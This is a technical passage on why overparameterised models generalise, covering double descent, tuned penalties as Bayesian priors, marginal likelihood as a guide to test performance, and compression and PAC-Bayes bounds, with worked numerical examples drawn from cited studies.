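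Belkin and colleagues made double descent widely known in 2019, though Wilson traces it to work by Opper and colleagues in 1989. Windows on Theory's *Deep Double Descent* (2019) describes the same rise and fall in test error as a single network trains, and cases in which a larger training set makes the test error worse. The peak does not require noisy data. In *Double Descent* (2026), Trefethen fitted polynomials of degree up to 100 to 51 exact values of a smooth function, and the error still rose to a peak and fell again.

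A Bayesian might suspect that the choice of penalty explains double descent, because most of the well-known curves come from models with no penalty or a weak one, which corresponds to a very broad prior.

### The peak in linear regression

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, derive exact formulas for linear regression with $p$ independent inputs and $n$ examples, in the limit where both are large. Let $\rho=p/n$ be the ratio of parameters to examples, σ² the noise variance and $r^2$ the sum of the squared true coefficients, which is also the variance of the signal. Without a penalty, and with the minimum-norm fit above the threshold, the excess error (the squared error beyond the unavoidable noise) is

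$$\sigma^2\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\ \ (\rho<1),\qquad r^2\Big(1-\frac1\rho\Big)+\frac{\sigma^2}{\rho-1}\ \ (\rho>1).$$

If both variances are 1 and there are 1.1 parameters per example, this gives 0.09 + 10 = 10.09. Predicting zero every time would give an excess error of only 1. With the best squared penalty, the formula for these variances simplifies to

$$\frac{\sqrt{1+4\rho^2}-1}{2\rho},$$

which is 0.64 at the same ratio. The table compares the two fits, and its last column gives the effective number of parameters in the penalised fit when there are 1,000 examples.

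| Parameters per example | Excess error, no penalty | Excess error, best penalty | Effective parameters, best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 293 |
| 0.9 | 9.00 | 0.59 | 370 |
| 1 | Infinite | 0.62 | 382 |
| 1.1 | 10.09 | 0.64 | 392 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.78 | 438 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 0.95 | 488 |

The peak comes from directions in input space along which the training inputs are small. Let $s^2$ be the sum of the squared inputs along one direction. If the data determine the coefficient in that direction, an exact fit estimates it with an expected squared error of $\sigma^2/s^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. When there are about as many inputs as examples, $s^2$ is tiny in some directions, so this error is very large. With more inputs, the examples are less likely to be nearly redundant, so the smallest nonzero values of $s^2$ increase again and the error falls.

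Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, show that with the best penalty each direction instead contributes

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2+\sigma^2/\tau^2},\qquad \tau^2=\frac{r^2}{p}.$$

For $s^2=0.01$ and σ² = τ² = 1, the exact fit has an expected squared error of 100 and the penalised fit has one of 0.99. The penalised fit's expected error cannot exceed τ², however small $s^2$ becomes.

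Here τ² is the average squared true coefficient, and the best penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior with that variance. At 1.1 parameters per example, a penalty ten times too weak gives an excess error of 1.29, and one a hundred times too weak gives 4.06. A penalty ten times too strong gives 0.86, so near the threshold, shrinking too much does less harm than shrinking too little.

The peak therefore comes from a missing or badly set prior, not from having many parameters. With the right prior, the effective number of parameters stays well below the number of examples, and the error does not peak when the raw parameter count passes the number of examples. Choosing the penalty does not require knowing τ² in advance. Hastie and colleagues prove that choosing it by leave-one-out cross-validation gives the same error as the right prior in the large-sample limit, at least when the true coefficients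 are random with equal variances.

Large models do worse in the last rows of the table. The unpenalised error falls from its peak but never drops below 1, so with this much noise an overparameterised exact fit is always worse than predicting zero. The penalised error also rises steadily with the number of parameters.

### Adding parameters to a fixed problem

The penalised error rises because the problem changes from row to row. Each row spreads the same total signal over more coefficients, which makes each coefficient harder to estimate. Enlarging a network, by contrast, leaves the problem unchanged and lets the model represent more of it.

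We can imitate this with 1,000 examples and a signal that depends equally on 2,000 inputs, varying how many of those inputs the model uses. The inputs it leaves out act as extra noise. With signal and noise variances of 1, Hastie and colleagues' formulas show that the excess error under the best penalty falls from 0.95 with 500 inputs to 0.90 with 1,000 and 0.78 with all 2,000. Without a penalty, the error rises from 2.5 with 500 inputs to infinity with 1,000, then falls to 1.5 with all 2,000.

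Nakkiran and colleagues prove this for a nearly identical model, regression on a random projection of the inputs. With the best penalty, expected test error never rises as the model grows, and in ordinary regression with independent Gaussian inputs it never rises with more data. Both results hold at any finite size and for every linear rule, whereas the usual Bayesian argument shows only that the error cannot rise on average over rules drawn from the prior.

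The result depends on a prior that suits the inputs. Hastie and colleagues also consider inputs added in decreasing order of usefulness. In one case, with a signal variance of 5 and a noise variance of 1, the error under the best penalty is about 3.5 at half a parameter per example, 3.2 at one and 4.2 at five. The optimum is close to the threshold, where the unpenalised fit is at its worst. A single τ² applies the same prior to the nearly useless late inputs as to the valuable early ones, so extra inputs can raise the error even when we tune τ². A prior whose variance fell with the usefulness of the inputs would avoid this.

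Nakkiran and colleagues give a small example of the same weakness. In 98% of cases the first of two inputs is active and the answer is exactly 1. In the other 2% the second is active and the answer is +20 or −20 at random. Even with the best single penalty, the expected squared error rises from below 8.157 with one training example to above 8.179 with two. In both cases, 8 of that error is unavoidable. The second input's coefficient needs heavy shrinkage, while the first's needs hardly any. A hierarchical prior with a separate scale for each coefficient could in principle provide both, though two examples would not be enough.

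The best penalty is sometimes zero, as in another of Hastie and colleagues' models, where every input is a noisy measurement of the same few hidden variables, which determine the answer. Adding inputs averages out the measurement noise, so error falls as the model grows. With many more inputs than examples, the unpenalised minimum-norm fit has the lowest error, even when the labels are noisy, because the noise in the inputs acts roughly like a penalty. A network without weight decay may likewise get an adequate prior from its inputs and architecture.

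In *Bayesian Inference for Consistent Predictions in Overparameterized Nonlinear Regression*, Wakayama (2024) builds a prior from half the examples, without their labels. The prior gives the coefficients more variance in the directions in which these inputs vary most. He then computes the posterior from the other half, with labels. He proves that the predictions approach the truth even when the number of parameters grows faster than the number of examples, provided that most of the variation in the inputs lies in relatively few directions. The proof covers logistic regression and models with a single neuron, but not deep networks.

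### Tuned penalties in networks

Nakkiran and colleagues tested whether tuning the penalty removes the peak in models closer to those used in practice. They first used a network with one hidden layer whose incoming weights were fixed at random values, and trained its output weights on 500 images of clothing. As they added hidden units, the test error peaked with little or no penalty but not with the best penalty.

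They then trained five-layer convolutional networks of varying widths on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, for a million steps each. Without weight decay, or with too little, the error showed double descent. With the best weight decay for each width, it was, in their words, "largely monotonic".

That is weaker than the theorem. No single amount of weight decay was best at every width, so someone who tuned the penalty on a small network and then enlarged the network could see a peak in test error again. Strong weight decay also made training unstable, so the researchers had to use the network with the lowest training loss from the last 5,000 steps. They acknowledge that their results do not explain why large networks usually improve with more data even when nobody tunes the penalty carefully.

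### Occam's razor and the prior within a model

Polson and Sokolov (2025), in *Bayesian Double Descent*, explain how very large models can predict well even though the marginal likelihood tends to favour small ones. They separate the comparison of models from the predictions of each model. They use the marginal likelihood to compare models of different sizes, and Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, applies to this comparison. Each model's predictions depend on the prior over its parameters, and a suitable prior can make even a very large model predict well.

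Polson and Sokolov give the example of the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. Suppose an arithmetic progression has a whole-number start and step, each equally likely to be anything from −50 to 50. Only one of the 101² combinations fits, so the marginal likelihood is about 0.0001. A cubic can also fit the sequence, but they point out that it would spread its probability over more possibilities.

If we give the cubic four whole-number coefficients from the same range, again only one combination fits, so its marginal likelihood is 10,201 times lower than the smaller model's. Yet the fitted cubic is the straight line $4x-5$, so both models predict 15 as the next number, even though the razor strongly favours the smaller one.

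Adding a fourth-power term makes the model overparameterised, because it now has five coefficients to fit four numbers. Two curves in the range now fit exactly: the straight line and a curve that predicts 39. If all coefficients are equally likely, the two predictions are equally likely too. With a bell-shaped prior of standard deviation 10 on each coefficient, the line is more than a hundred million times as probable, because the other curve has coefficients as large as 35 and −46.

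This separation is sound, but it leaves little for a Bayesian theory of double descent to explain. Polson and Sokolov define Bayesian double descent as a second fall in the posterior mean's prediction error beyond the threshold. In the regression above, that error has no peak under the right prior, so there is no second descent. They come close to saying this when they write that double descent may be "partly a mirage" produced by the choice of prior.

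### Is a good overparameterised model free?

Polson and Sokolov's main demonstration uses 20 noisy measurements of $\sin(5x)$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, with a noise standard deviation of 0.3. They fit polynomials of degree 1 to 50, written as sums of Legendre polynomials, a standard set of curves that oscillate more as their degree rises. When more than one polynomial fits the data exactly, they choose the minimum-norm one.

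A straight line is too simple for the curve, but a degree-5 polynomial follows it well. Around degree 20, the polynomial passes through every measurement and swings wildly between them. At degree 50, the swings are smaller and the test error is lower than around degree 20. Polson and Sokolov conclude that "we just over-parametrise and get a good model for free" instead of searching for the best degree.

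Their comparison does not support this. They call degree 5 the "classical optimum" and say only that degree 50 beats degree 20, the worst case. They give no error figures, but we can calculate part of the comparison. At the 20 measured positions, an exact fit reproduces all the noise, so its expected squared error there is 0.3² = 0.09. The degree-5 fit has six coefficients, so it reproduces 6/20 of the noise variance, or 0.027. It also cannot match the sine curve exactly, which adds at most about 0.005 on average. The degree-50 fit's error at these positions is therefore nearly three times that of the degree-5 fit, and it also has to interpolate between them.

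The minimum-norm rule also implies a choice of prior. Writing the same polynomials in plain powers of $x$ would change which exact fit has the smallest coefficients, and so change the predictions. Polson and Sokolov describe a better option, Young's 1977 prior, which gives higher-degree terms a smaller variance, much like the penalty on Wilson's polynomial of order 150. With such a prior the choice of degree hardly matters, but the modeller still has to choose how fast the variances fall.

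### Soft preferences and compressed networks

Wilson calls a graded preference of this kind a soft inductive bias, as opposed to a restriction that rules some solutions out. For example, instead of building a convolutional network, one could penalise a fully connected network for departing from the convolutional pattern of shared weights. The network could still depart from the pattern where the data required it. In Wilson's experiments on three curves of varying complexity, a 15th-order polynomial with a penalty that grew with the order of each term did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-order polynomial at every training set size.

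To turn this preference into a guarantee, Wilson uses a bound for a countable set of possible models. Fix a prior probability $P(h)$ for every model $h$ before seeing the data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

$$\text{test error}\le\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{\log\frac{1}{P(h)}+\log\frac1\delta}{2n}},$$

where the test error is the expected error rate on new cases. The number of weights does not appear. A prior that favours compressible models gives a network that takes up $C$ bits after compression a value of $\log 1/P(h)$ of at most $C\log 2+2\log C$.

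Suppose a network trained on 50,000 images compresses to 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits, and misclassifies 2% of the training images. At 95% confidence, the numerator is about 5,566 and the square root is 0.236. Adding the 2% training error gives a bound of 25.6% on the test error, well below the 90% error rate of random guessing among ten classes. A network with a million 32-bit weights and no training errors would have to compress by a factor of about 270 before its bound fell below 90%.

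The same bound separates real labels from random ones. Fifty thousand random labels from ten classes contain about 166,000 bits, and a network that reproduces them all will almost certainly take about that many to describe. The square root is then 1.07, so the bound is above 100% and guarantees nothing. The compressed size of the trained network therefore passes the random-label test, unlike the formula for weight decay. Wilson cites a bound of this kind by Lotfi and colleagues. It limits the test error on CIFAR-10 to 16.6% with 95% confidence for a network with millions of weights.

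PAC-Bayes bounds are a refinement that applies to a distribution $Q$ over models. They replace $\log 1/P(h)$ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior to $Q$. For a single weight with prior variance τ² and a Gaussian $Q$ with mean μ and variance $v$, this is

$$\frac{\mu^2}{2\tau^2}+\frac12\left(\frac{v}{\tau^2}-1-\log\frac{v}{\tau^2}\right).$$

The first term is the weight-decay penalty. The second measures how precisely the network needs the weight to be set. With a prior standard deviation of 0.2, a weight that must equal 0.2 to within 0.02 adds 2.3 nats, and ten thousand such weights would add roughly 48 percentage points to the bound for 50,000 images. Weights that can keep their prior distribution add nothing, as in Shaw and colleagues' code. This connects a Gaussian prior to generalisation more directly than the MAP formula does, because it also accounts for how much each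 weight can still vary.

Researchers have extended these bounds to language models with billions of weights. They had to account for a loss with no upper limit and for the fact that each token (a word or piece of a word) depends on those before it. Wilson reports that the bounds are non-vacuous, meaning they guarantee better performance than guessing, and that recent versions become tighter as models grow. After training, larger models often compress into smaller files than small models do.

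The bounds certify a network after training but don't explain how training found it. As Wilson notes, the prior in the bound need not resemble any prior used in training, so a tight bound isn't evidence that weight decay made the network compressible. His own explanation is that solutions where the loss is flat occupy a growing share of weight space as a network gets larger. He supports this with an experiment in which Chiang and colleagues drew weights at random until a network fit the training data, and found that such networks generalised competitively with trained ones.

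The same idea accounts for double descent. For a residual network on CIFAR-100, the effective number of parameters, counted essentially as MacKay did, rose up to the interpolation threshold and then fell along with the test error, even though the number of weights kept growing. But Wilson concedes that this count, as a measure of flatness, depends on how one parameterises the network, and that flatter solutions do not always generalise better.

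### Language models with too little data

Engineers have usually trained language models on so much text that few passages need repeating. But computing power is growing faster than the supply of text, and overfitting becomes a problem again when a large model is trained on little text.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text, repeating the data as many times as helped. With the customary weight decay of 0.1, too many repetitions raised the loss on new text, and so did too many parameters. Even with the best number of repetitions for each size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

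They then tuned weight decay together with the learning rate and the number of passes through the text:

| Parameters | Weight decay | Learning rate | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 0.003 | 16 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 0.003 | 16 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 0.001 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 0.001 | 8 |

The best weight decay was up to 32 times the customary value, and the loss now fell with every increase in size. With $N$ in billions of parameters, it followed

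$$\text{loss}\approx 3.43+\frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}}.$$

Doubling the model size roughly halves the part of the loss above its limit of 3.43. Under an earlier, widely used scaling law for language models, with an exponent of 0.34, doubling the size removes only about a fifth of the corresponding term. Kim and colleagues point out that regression theory predicts steady improvement with size when penalties are tuned. The evidence for the exact curve is weaker, because they fitted its three constants to only four model sizes, though repeating the runs with other random seeds moved the limit by at most 0.02.

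Averaging the outputs of several separately trained models made better use of the data than training a single very large one. With models of 300 million parameters, averaging gave a projected limit of 3.34, and three models were enough to do better than the single-model limit of 3.43. Allowing each model to overfit more, with weaker weight decay and more passes over the data, lowered the projected limit to 3.27. The best penalty therefore depends on whether the plan is to use one model or average several, whereas a prior that described beliefs about the weights would be the same in both cases.

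Later work finds that the best weight decay also depends on how long training lasts. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), a value of 0.1 was best for short training, but stronger values did better as computation increased. With 100 million distinct tokens, 1.0 became the best value at about 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. With 400 million, it became the best at about 13 times as much computation. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) likewise reports that more repetition requires much stronger weight decay, up to 1.6 for a model with only 30 million parameters.

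The formula λ = 1/(nτ²) implies that a fixed prior calls for a larger λ when examples are scarce. But rereading the same text adds no data and should not change the prior. One explanation is that short training is itself regularisation. Hastie and colleagues note that stopping gradient descent early has nearly the same effect as a squared penalty in linear regression, so a model would need more weight decay the longer it trains. By the same reasoning, weight decay may be unnecessary when training is short or text is plentiful. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) found that weight decay consistently worsened the loss that models approached as they grew, when every model trained for the same number of steps.

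The settings in Kim and colleagues' table are also hard to translate into prior variances. Their training algorithm, AdamW, shrinks the weights separately from the gradient step, by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. Weight decay quadruples from the smallest model to the largest, but at the listed learning rates the shrinkage per step rises by only a third, from 0.24% to 0.32%.

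## Whether marginal likelihood predicts test performance

The language-model experiments used the weight decay that gave the lowest loss on new text, whereas fitting a hierarchical model would mean choosing the value with the highest marginal likelihood. If the hierarchical reading explains generalisation, the networks and penalty strengths with the highest marginal likelihood should also predict new data best.

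In *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (1992), MacKay compared marginal likelihood with test error for small networks of different sizes on regression problems. When all the weights shared one prior variance, the two were poorly correlated. MacKay saw no reason for the inputs, hidden units and outputs to be on the same scale, so he gave one variance to the weights into the hidden units, another to the hidden units' biases, and a third to the output weights and biases. Test performance improved and the correlation became much stronger.

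MacKay concluded that marginal likelihood is a good guide for models "well matched to a problem", and that a poor correlation with test performance is a sign that the model needs improving. This is hard to refute, because one can always blame a poor correlation on the model. But it suggests that a finer hierarchy should improve both the model's predictions and the correlation, which can be tested.

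### Small networks without the Gaussian approximation

MacKay had to approximate the posterior by a Gaussian. Javid, Handley and colleagues (2020), in *Compromise-free Bayesian neural networks*, used nested sampling instead. The algorithm starts with 1,000 weight settings drawn from the prior, then repeatedly replaces the one that fits the data worst with a better-fitting draw from the prior. Each replacement shrinks the remaining share of the prior by about a thousandth, so the algorithm can add up the likelihoods, weighting each by the share of the prior removed at that step, even when the posterior has several peaks.

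Javid and colleagues fitted 49 combinations of architecture, activation function and prior to the Boston house price data, which has 506 records with 13 inputs each. They used half the records for training and half for testing, in ten random splits. The largest model had 156 parameters, including hyperparameters, which is fewer than the 253 training records, so none was overparameterised. Some models fixed the variance of every weight and of the noise at 1. Others had hyperpriors and learned the noise variance and the scales of the weights.

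In a network with two hidden layers of four units each, hierarchical priors with a separate scale for each layer cut the test error by a third, from 0.272 to 0.179, while the log marginal likelihood rose from −289 to −115. Much of that rise had to do with the noise variance, which had been fixed at 1. That was far too large, because the prices were scaled to have a total variance of 1. In a plain linear regression, learning the noise variance and one prior scale raised the log marginal likelihood by 93 nats but left the test error at 0.34. A better noise estimate makes the error bars more accurate but doesn't necessarily improve the predictions.

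Javid and colleagues found no trend between marginal likelihood and test error among networks of different sizes with fixed priors. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, going from two units to eight lowered the test error from 0.253 to 0.222 but made the marginal likelihood about 8,000 times smaller. They report that a correlation appeared with hierarchical priors and was stronger when each layer had its own scales, as MacKay had found.

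The reported results don't include correlation coefficients, but they allow a rough check. For the eight architectures with two or four units per layer and tanh activation, the rank correlation between marginal likelihood and accuracy is 0.38 with fixed priors, 0.29 with one learned scale for all the weights and 0.69 with separate scales for each layer. The direction agrees with MacKay's account, but the evidence is weak because a rank correlation across eight architectures has to exceed about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level.

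A finer hierarchy, which gives each input of a layer its own scale as in automatic relevance determination, produced higher test errors than one scale per layer. For the network with two layers of four units, the error was 0.203 with a scale per input and 0.179 with a scale per layer, although the log marginal likelihoods were nearly the same, at −115.8 and −115.4. Averaging networks in proportion to their marginal likelihoods worked slightly better than picking one, and the best such average had an error of 0.173.

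### Why early mistakes count so much

Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, argue that marginal likelihood is the wrong quantity for predicting generalisation, even if one can compute it exactly. Its logarithm is the sum of the model's scores for predicting each example from those before it:

$$\log p(D)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(D_i\mid D_1,\dots,D_{i-1}).$$

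The last terms resemble a test on new data, but the first terms, which count just as much, measure how well the model predicts when it has seen almost no data.

Suppose model A has a log loss of 5 nats on each of the first 10 examples and 0.1 nats on every later one, while model B has a log loss of 0.3 nats on every example. Model A predicts better from the eleventh example on. But after 100 examples, A's total loss is 59 nats and B's is 30, so B's marginal likelihood is higher by a factor of about 4 trillion. A's marginal likelihood doesn't match B's until the 245th example.

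A thread on the Stan forum, *Cross-validation vs. marginal likelihoods*, quotes an equivalent description, in which the log marginal likelihood is found by leaving out $p$ examples, predicting them from the rest, and averaging the scores over every held-out set and every value of $p$. The average therefore includes tests in which the model trains on one example or none. Performance after training on so few examples matters little to someone choosing a network to train on 50,000 images.

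Lotfi and colleagues show the problem in a model whose marginal likelihood can be calculated exactly. They generated 100 noisy points from a sum of sine and cosine waves of nine frequencies, with smaller coefficients at higher frequencies. They fitted one model with all nine frequencies and one with only the lowest three, giving every coefficient a Gaussian prior of variance 1. The larger model contains the true function and fits much better, but its log marginal likelihood was 28.9, against 53.8 for the smaller model. The larger model predicted better from about 50 examples onward, yet its marginal likelihood stayed lower until there were 297 examples.

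When Lotfi and colleagues gave the higher frequencies smaller prior variances, to match how they had generated the data, the nine-frequency model predicted well from the start and had a higher marginal likelihood than the small model. This agrees with MacKay's advice to improve the prior when marginal likelihood correlates poorly with test performance. But they warn that following this advice without limit leads to overfitting, because a prior concentrated on one badly overfitted solution has a very high marginal likelihood. They demonstrated this with a Gaussian process whose prior mean was a small neural network. Tuning the network's weights to maximise the marginal likelihood made the prior mean follow the training data, and predictions elsewhere were poor and overconfident.

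They think the marginal likelihood is a good measure of how plausible a prior is before it is updated on the data, and that it suits comparisons between fixed scientific hypotheses. Choosing a network, however, depends on how well the posterior predicts.

### Leaving out the first terms

Their partial remedy is to drop the early terms and score only

$$\log p(D_m,\dots,D_n\mid D_1,\dots,D_{m-1}).$$

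They call this the conditional marginal likelihood, which treats the posterior from the first examples as the prior for the rest. In the invented example, dropping the first 10 of 100 terms leaves A with a loss of 9 nats and B with 27, so the comparison now favours A. With the wave functions, conditioning on about 85 of the 100 points gave 28.9 for the larger model and 11.5 for the smaller.

Whether the remedy works depends on how many early terms we drop. If we drop only the first five, A still loses 34 nats and B 28.5. In *Bayesian Model Selection*, a reply to Lotfi and colleagues, Kirsch (2023) argues more generally that early losses mostly come from a conflict between the prior and the data, which fades as data accumulate. Late losses come from misspecification, meaning that no setting of the weights gives the true distribution. When the models with the best priors are also the most misspecified,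 a score averaged over part of the learning curve can favour the wrong model. Kirsch adds that "low data" can still mean a large dataset.

The conditional version also explains less. It measures how well the model predicts some examples after fitting the others, so it is close to an ordinary validation score, except that it scores the held-out examples jointly and each prediction can use the examples before it. Validation scores predict test performance whether or not a hierarchical model describes the network. The original marginal likelihood was interesting because it came from the prior and the training data alone.

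### Learning penalties during training

Setting penalty strengths is a more modest use of marginal likelihood than choosing between networks. In *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*, Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021) adapted MacKay's method to image-classification networks. Like him, they fitted a Gaussian to one peak of the posterior (the Laplace approximation). The full table of curvatures has a row and a column for every weight, so they kept only its diagonal or a compact approximation for each layer. The diagonal versions often worked well here, although MacKay had thought such versions "no good".

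The algorithm trains the weights as usual for several passes through the data, then takes about 100 steps adjusting the penalty strengths to raise the estimated marginal likelihood. It repeats this until training ends. Each layer has its own penalty, and a residual network can have around 400 penalties. The slower of the two main versions takes about twice as long as one ordinary training run. Cross-validation could try only two combinations of penalty strengths in that time.

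Setting the penalties by marginal likelihood, rather than by cross-validation or from earlier work, raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 77.4% to 80.5% for a convolutional network and from 83.7% to 86.1% for a residual network. The predicted probabilities improved more. For the residual network, the average test loss fell from 1.06 nats to 0.60, or to 0.46 with the diagonal version. When Immer and colleagues added altered copies of the training images, a standard technique, the ordinary network was just as accurate, though its probabilities were still worse. They also had to count the likelihood five times to allow for the altered copies.

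The method was less reliable on small data sets. It matched or beat cross-validated Bayesian methods on six of eight regression tasks. On a set of yacht measurements, its average test loss was 1.5 to 5.9 nats, depending on the approximation, compared with 1.0 for the best cross-validated method.

Counting the data more than once was essential in the fine-tuning experiments where the standard variational bound favoured a network with 28.6% accuracy. An earlier version of that work, *Learning the Regularization Strength for Deep Fine-Tuning via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective* (Harvey, Petrov and Hughes, 2024), explains that the reweighted objective is still a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood because the log-probability of a class label is never positive, so multiplying it by more than 1 cannot raise the total.

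The bound is extremely loose, however. With 1,000 images and a multiplier of 1,000, an average training loss of 0.01 nats per image puts the bound below −10,000, whereas guessing every label at random from ten classes would score −2,303. The objective is therefore useful only for ranking penalty strengths. Its rankings need not match those of the true marginal likelihood, so the justification for using it is that it works in practice.

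How well it works depends on the centre of the prior. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a residual network that starts from pre-trained weights:

| Centre of the prior | Training images | Grid search | Learned strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 100 | 67.7% | 60.9% |
| Zero | 50,000 | 97.2% | 93.2% |
| Pre-trained weights | 100 | 68.1% | 70.6% |
| Pre-trained weights | 50,000 | 97.1% | 96.8% |

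When Harvey and colleagues centred the prior on the pre-trained weights, the penalty strengths they learned worked about as well as those from grid search, or better when images were scarce. When the prior was centred on zero, as in ordinary weight decay, the learned strengths performed four to seven percentage points worse. The grid search could turn weight decay off, which may be why it did well with either centre. Learning the width of the prior helps only if the prior is centred on sensible values, just as partial pooling of the hundred schools would fail if it pulled their averages towards zero.

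### A criterion for exact fits

The Laplace approximation works best when the data determine every weight, which they don't in an overparameterised network. Watanabe's formula allows for undetermined weights, but only when examples are plentiful. Hodgkinson, van der Heide and colleagues (2023), in *The Interpolating Information Criterion for Overparameterized Models*, instead study models that have more weights than examples and fit the data exactly. They prove that every such model has a dual with the same marginal likelihood but fewer parameters than examples. The Laplace approximation is often usable in the dual even when it fails in the original. *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators* (2026) builds on this work for linear models.

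Linear regression shows what such a criterion measures. Let $X$ be the table of inputs, with one row for each of $n$ examples, and let the coefficients have independent Gaussian priors with variance τ². If there is no noise, the outputs $y$ are jointly Gaussian with covariance $\tau^2XX^{\top}$, so

$$-\log p(y)=\frac{\lVert\theta_*\rVert^2}{2\tau^2}+\frac n2\log(2\pi\tau^2)+\frac12\log\det(XX^{\top}),$$

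where $\theta_*$ is the minimum-norm fit. The best τ² is $\lVert\theta_*\rVert^2/n$. Substituting it and dropping constants leaves

$$\frac n2\log\lVert\theta_*\rVert^2+\frac12\log\det(XX^{\top}).$$

Lower values are better. The first term is low when small coefficients can reproduce the data. The second is high when the model could have produced a wide range of other outputs. There is no separate term for the number of coefficients.

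The earlier problem had 1,000 examples and a signal that depends equally on 2,000 inputs, with signal and noise variances of 1. A model that uses 1,100 of the inputs and one that uses all of them can both fit the examples exactly. The squared length of $\theta_*$ is about 15 in the smaller model and 1.5 in the larger, and the criterion favours the larger by about 630 nats. The larger model also predicts better, with an excess error of about 1.5 compared with 15 for the smaller. The standard formula, which subtracts half of log $n$ for each parameter, would favour the smaller model by about 3,100 nats.

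Both candidates here are exact fits, though, and the best penalised fit to all 2,000 inputs has an excess error of only 0.78. We can't use a criterion that assumes an exact fit to decide when an inexact one would be better. For more general models, Hodgkinson and colleagues report that their criterion agrees with known results on overparameterised models. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than correctly predicting which of several deep networks will do best. *A PAC-Bayesian Perspective on the Interpolating Information Criterion* (2023) uses the same techniques to derive a bound on test performance for a wide class of models and priors.

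### Ranking architectures and setting scales

The two most direct tests on larger networks seem to contradict each other. Immer and colleagues trained around 40 networks per data set, learning a penalty for each layer, and ranked them by marginal likelihood and by test accuracy. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.97 on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 0.69 on a set of clothing images. Lotfi and colleagues followed the same set-up with 25 convolutional and residual networks but held the prior variance fixed. The correlation was positive at a variance of 0.01, negative at 10 and more negative at 1,000, although changing the variance hardly affected the networks' accuracy.

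The prior scale explains much of the disagreement. Raising the prior variance from 10 to 1,000 makes the prior ten times wider, which lowers the log marginal likelihood by log 10 = 2.3 nats for every weight that the data determine well. Large networks have more such weights, so their marginal likelihood falls the most, even if their predictions stay the same. When Lotfi and colleagues learned the scales instead, the correlation became positive again, and it was higher with one scale per layer than with one for the whole network. With a single scale, it was still negative among the convolutional networks alone.

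The range of networks probably matters too. Immer and colleagues tested networks with widths from 2 to 64 and depths from 1 to 110, so many of the comparisons were between networks of very different quality. Among the clothing classifiers, the marginal likelihood often favoured a much smaller network over a slightly more accurate one. Anyone choosing between good architectures needs help judging such small differences in accuracy.

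Neither team computed the true marginal likelihood, so some of the failures may be due to the Laplace approximation. Lotfi and colleagues illustrate this with a single weight $w$ that affects the data only through $\sin w$. Widening the prior brings in more equally good values of $w$, so the true marginal likelihood stays about the same. The Laplace approximation counts only one of those values, so its estimate falls. A network's posterior also has many separate peaks, so the approximation may be biased against wide priors there too. But the wave-function example involves no approximation, so better computation alone would not answer the objection. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) reviews the same dispute and takes a more favourable view, that marginal likelihood is a reasonable way to choose between networks.

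The marginal likelihood is more reliable for setting a few penalty strengths within one architecture, because the competing models then differ only in their scales, and the data usually contain plenty of information about those. In simulations by Lotfi and colleagues with Gaussian processes, maximising the marginal likelihood produced functions that were too smooth, mainly with fewer than 20 examples, and the bias faded with more data.

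There is also less room to overfit. PAC-Bayes bounds can use the marginal likelihood to guarantee test performance, but only for a prior fixed in advance. Lotfi and colleagues point out that comparing $k$ priors adds $\log k$ nats to the complexity term. If each of ten layers can have one of 20 penalty strengths, this adds 30 nats, which is negligible with 50,000 examples. Choosing 400 separate penalties from the same 20 strengths adds about 1,200 nats, enough to loosen the bound by up to 11 percentage points. If the prior mean has as many adjustable numbers as a network, the bound gives no useful guarantee.

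## What sampling the full posterior shows

Bayesian theory recommends averaging predictions over the posterior:

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw\;\approx\;\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}p(y\mid x,w_s),$$

where $w_1,\dots,w_S$ are draws from the posterior. If the prior and likelihood correctly describe how the data arose, no other method has a lower expected log loss on new cases. The guarantee doesn't cover ordinary training, which returns a single weight setting. Weight decay can therefore match a Gaussian prior exactly and still miss the benefits of using that prior in full.

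Averaging helps when the draws disagree. Suppose three draws give the correct label probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01. Their individual log losses average 1.54 nats. Their averaged prediction gives the label a probability of 0.66, for a loss of 0.41 nats.

The most probable weight setting (the MAP estimate) is a poor substitute for these draws, for the reason MacKay illustrated with his thin shell. ResNet-20, a 20-layer residual network, has about 270,000 weights. Under a Gaussian prior with variance 0.2, the squared weights in a draw add up to about 54,000, give or take 150, so a draw with nearly all its weights close to zero practically never occurs. The penalty on a typical draw is about 135,000 nats, whereas guessing the labels of 40,960 training images at random from ten classes gives a loss of only 94,000 nats. The MAP estimate avoids most of that penalty because it sets every weight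 that the data do not constrain to zero, whereas in a posterior draw those weights keep the spread of the prior.

### The cold posterior effect

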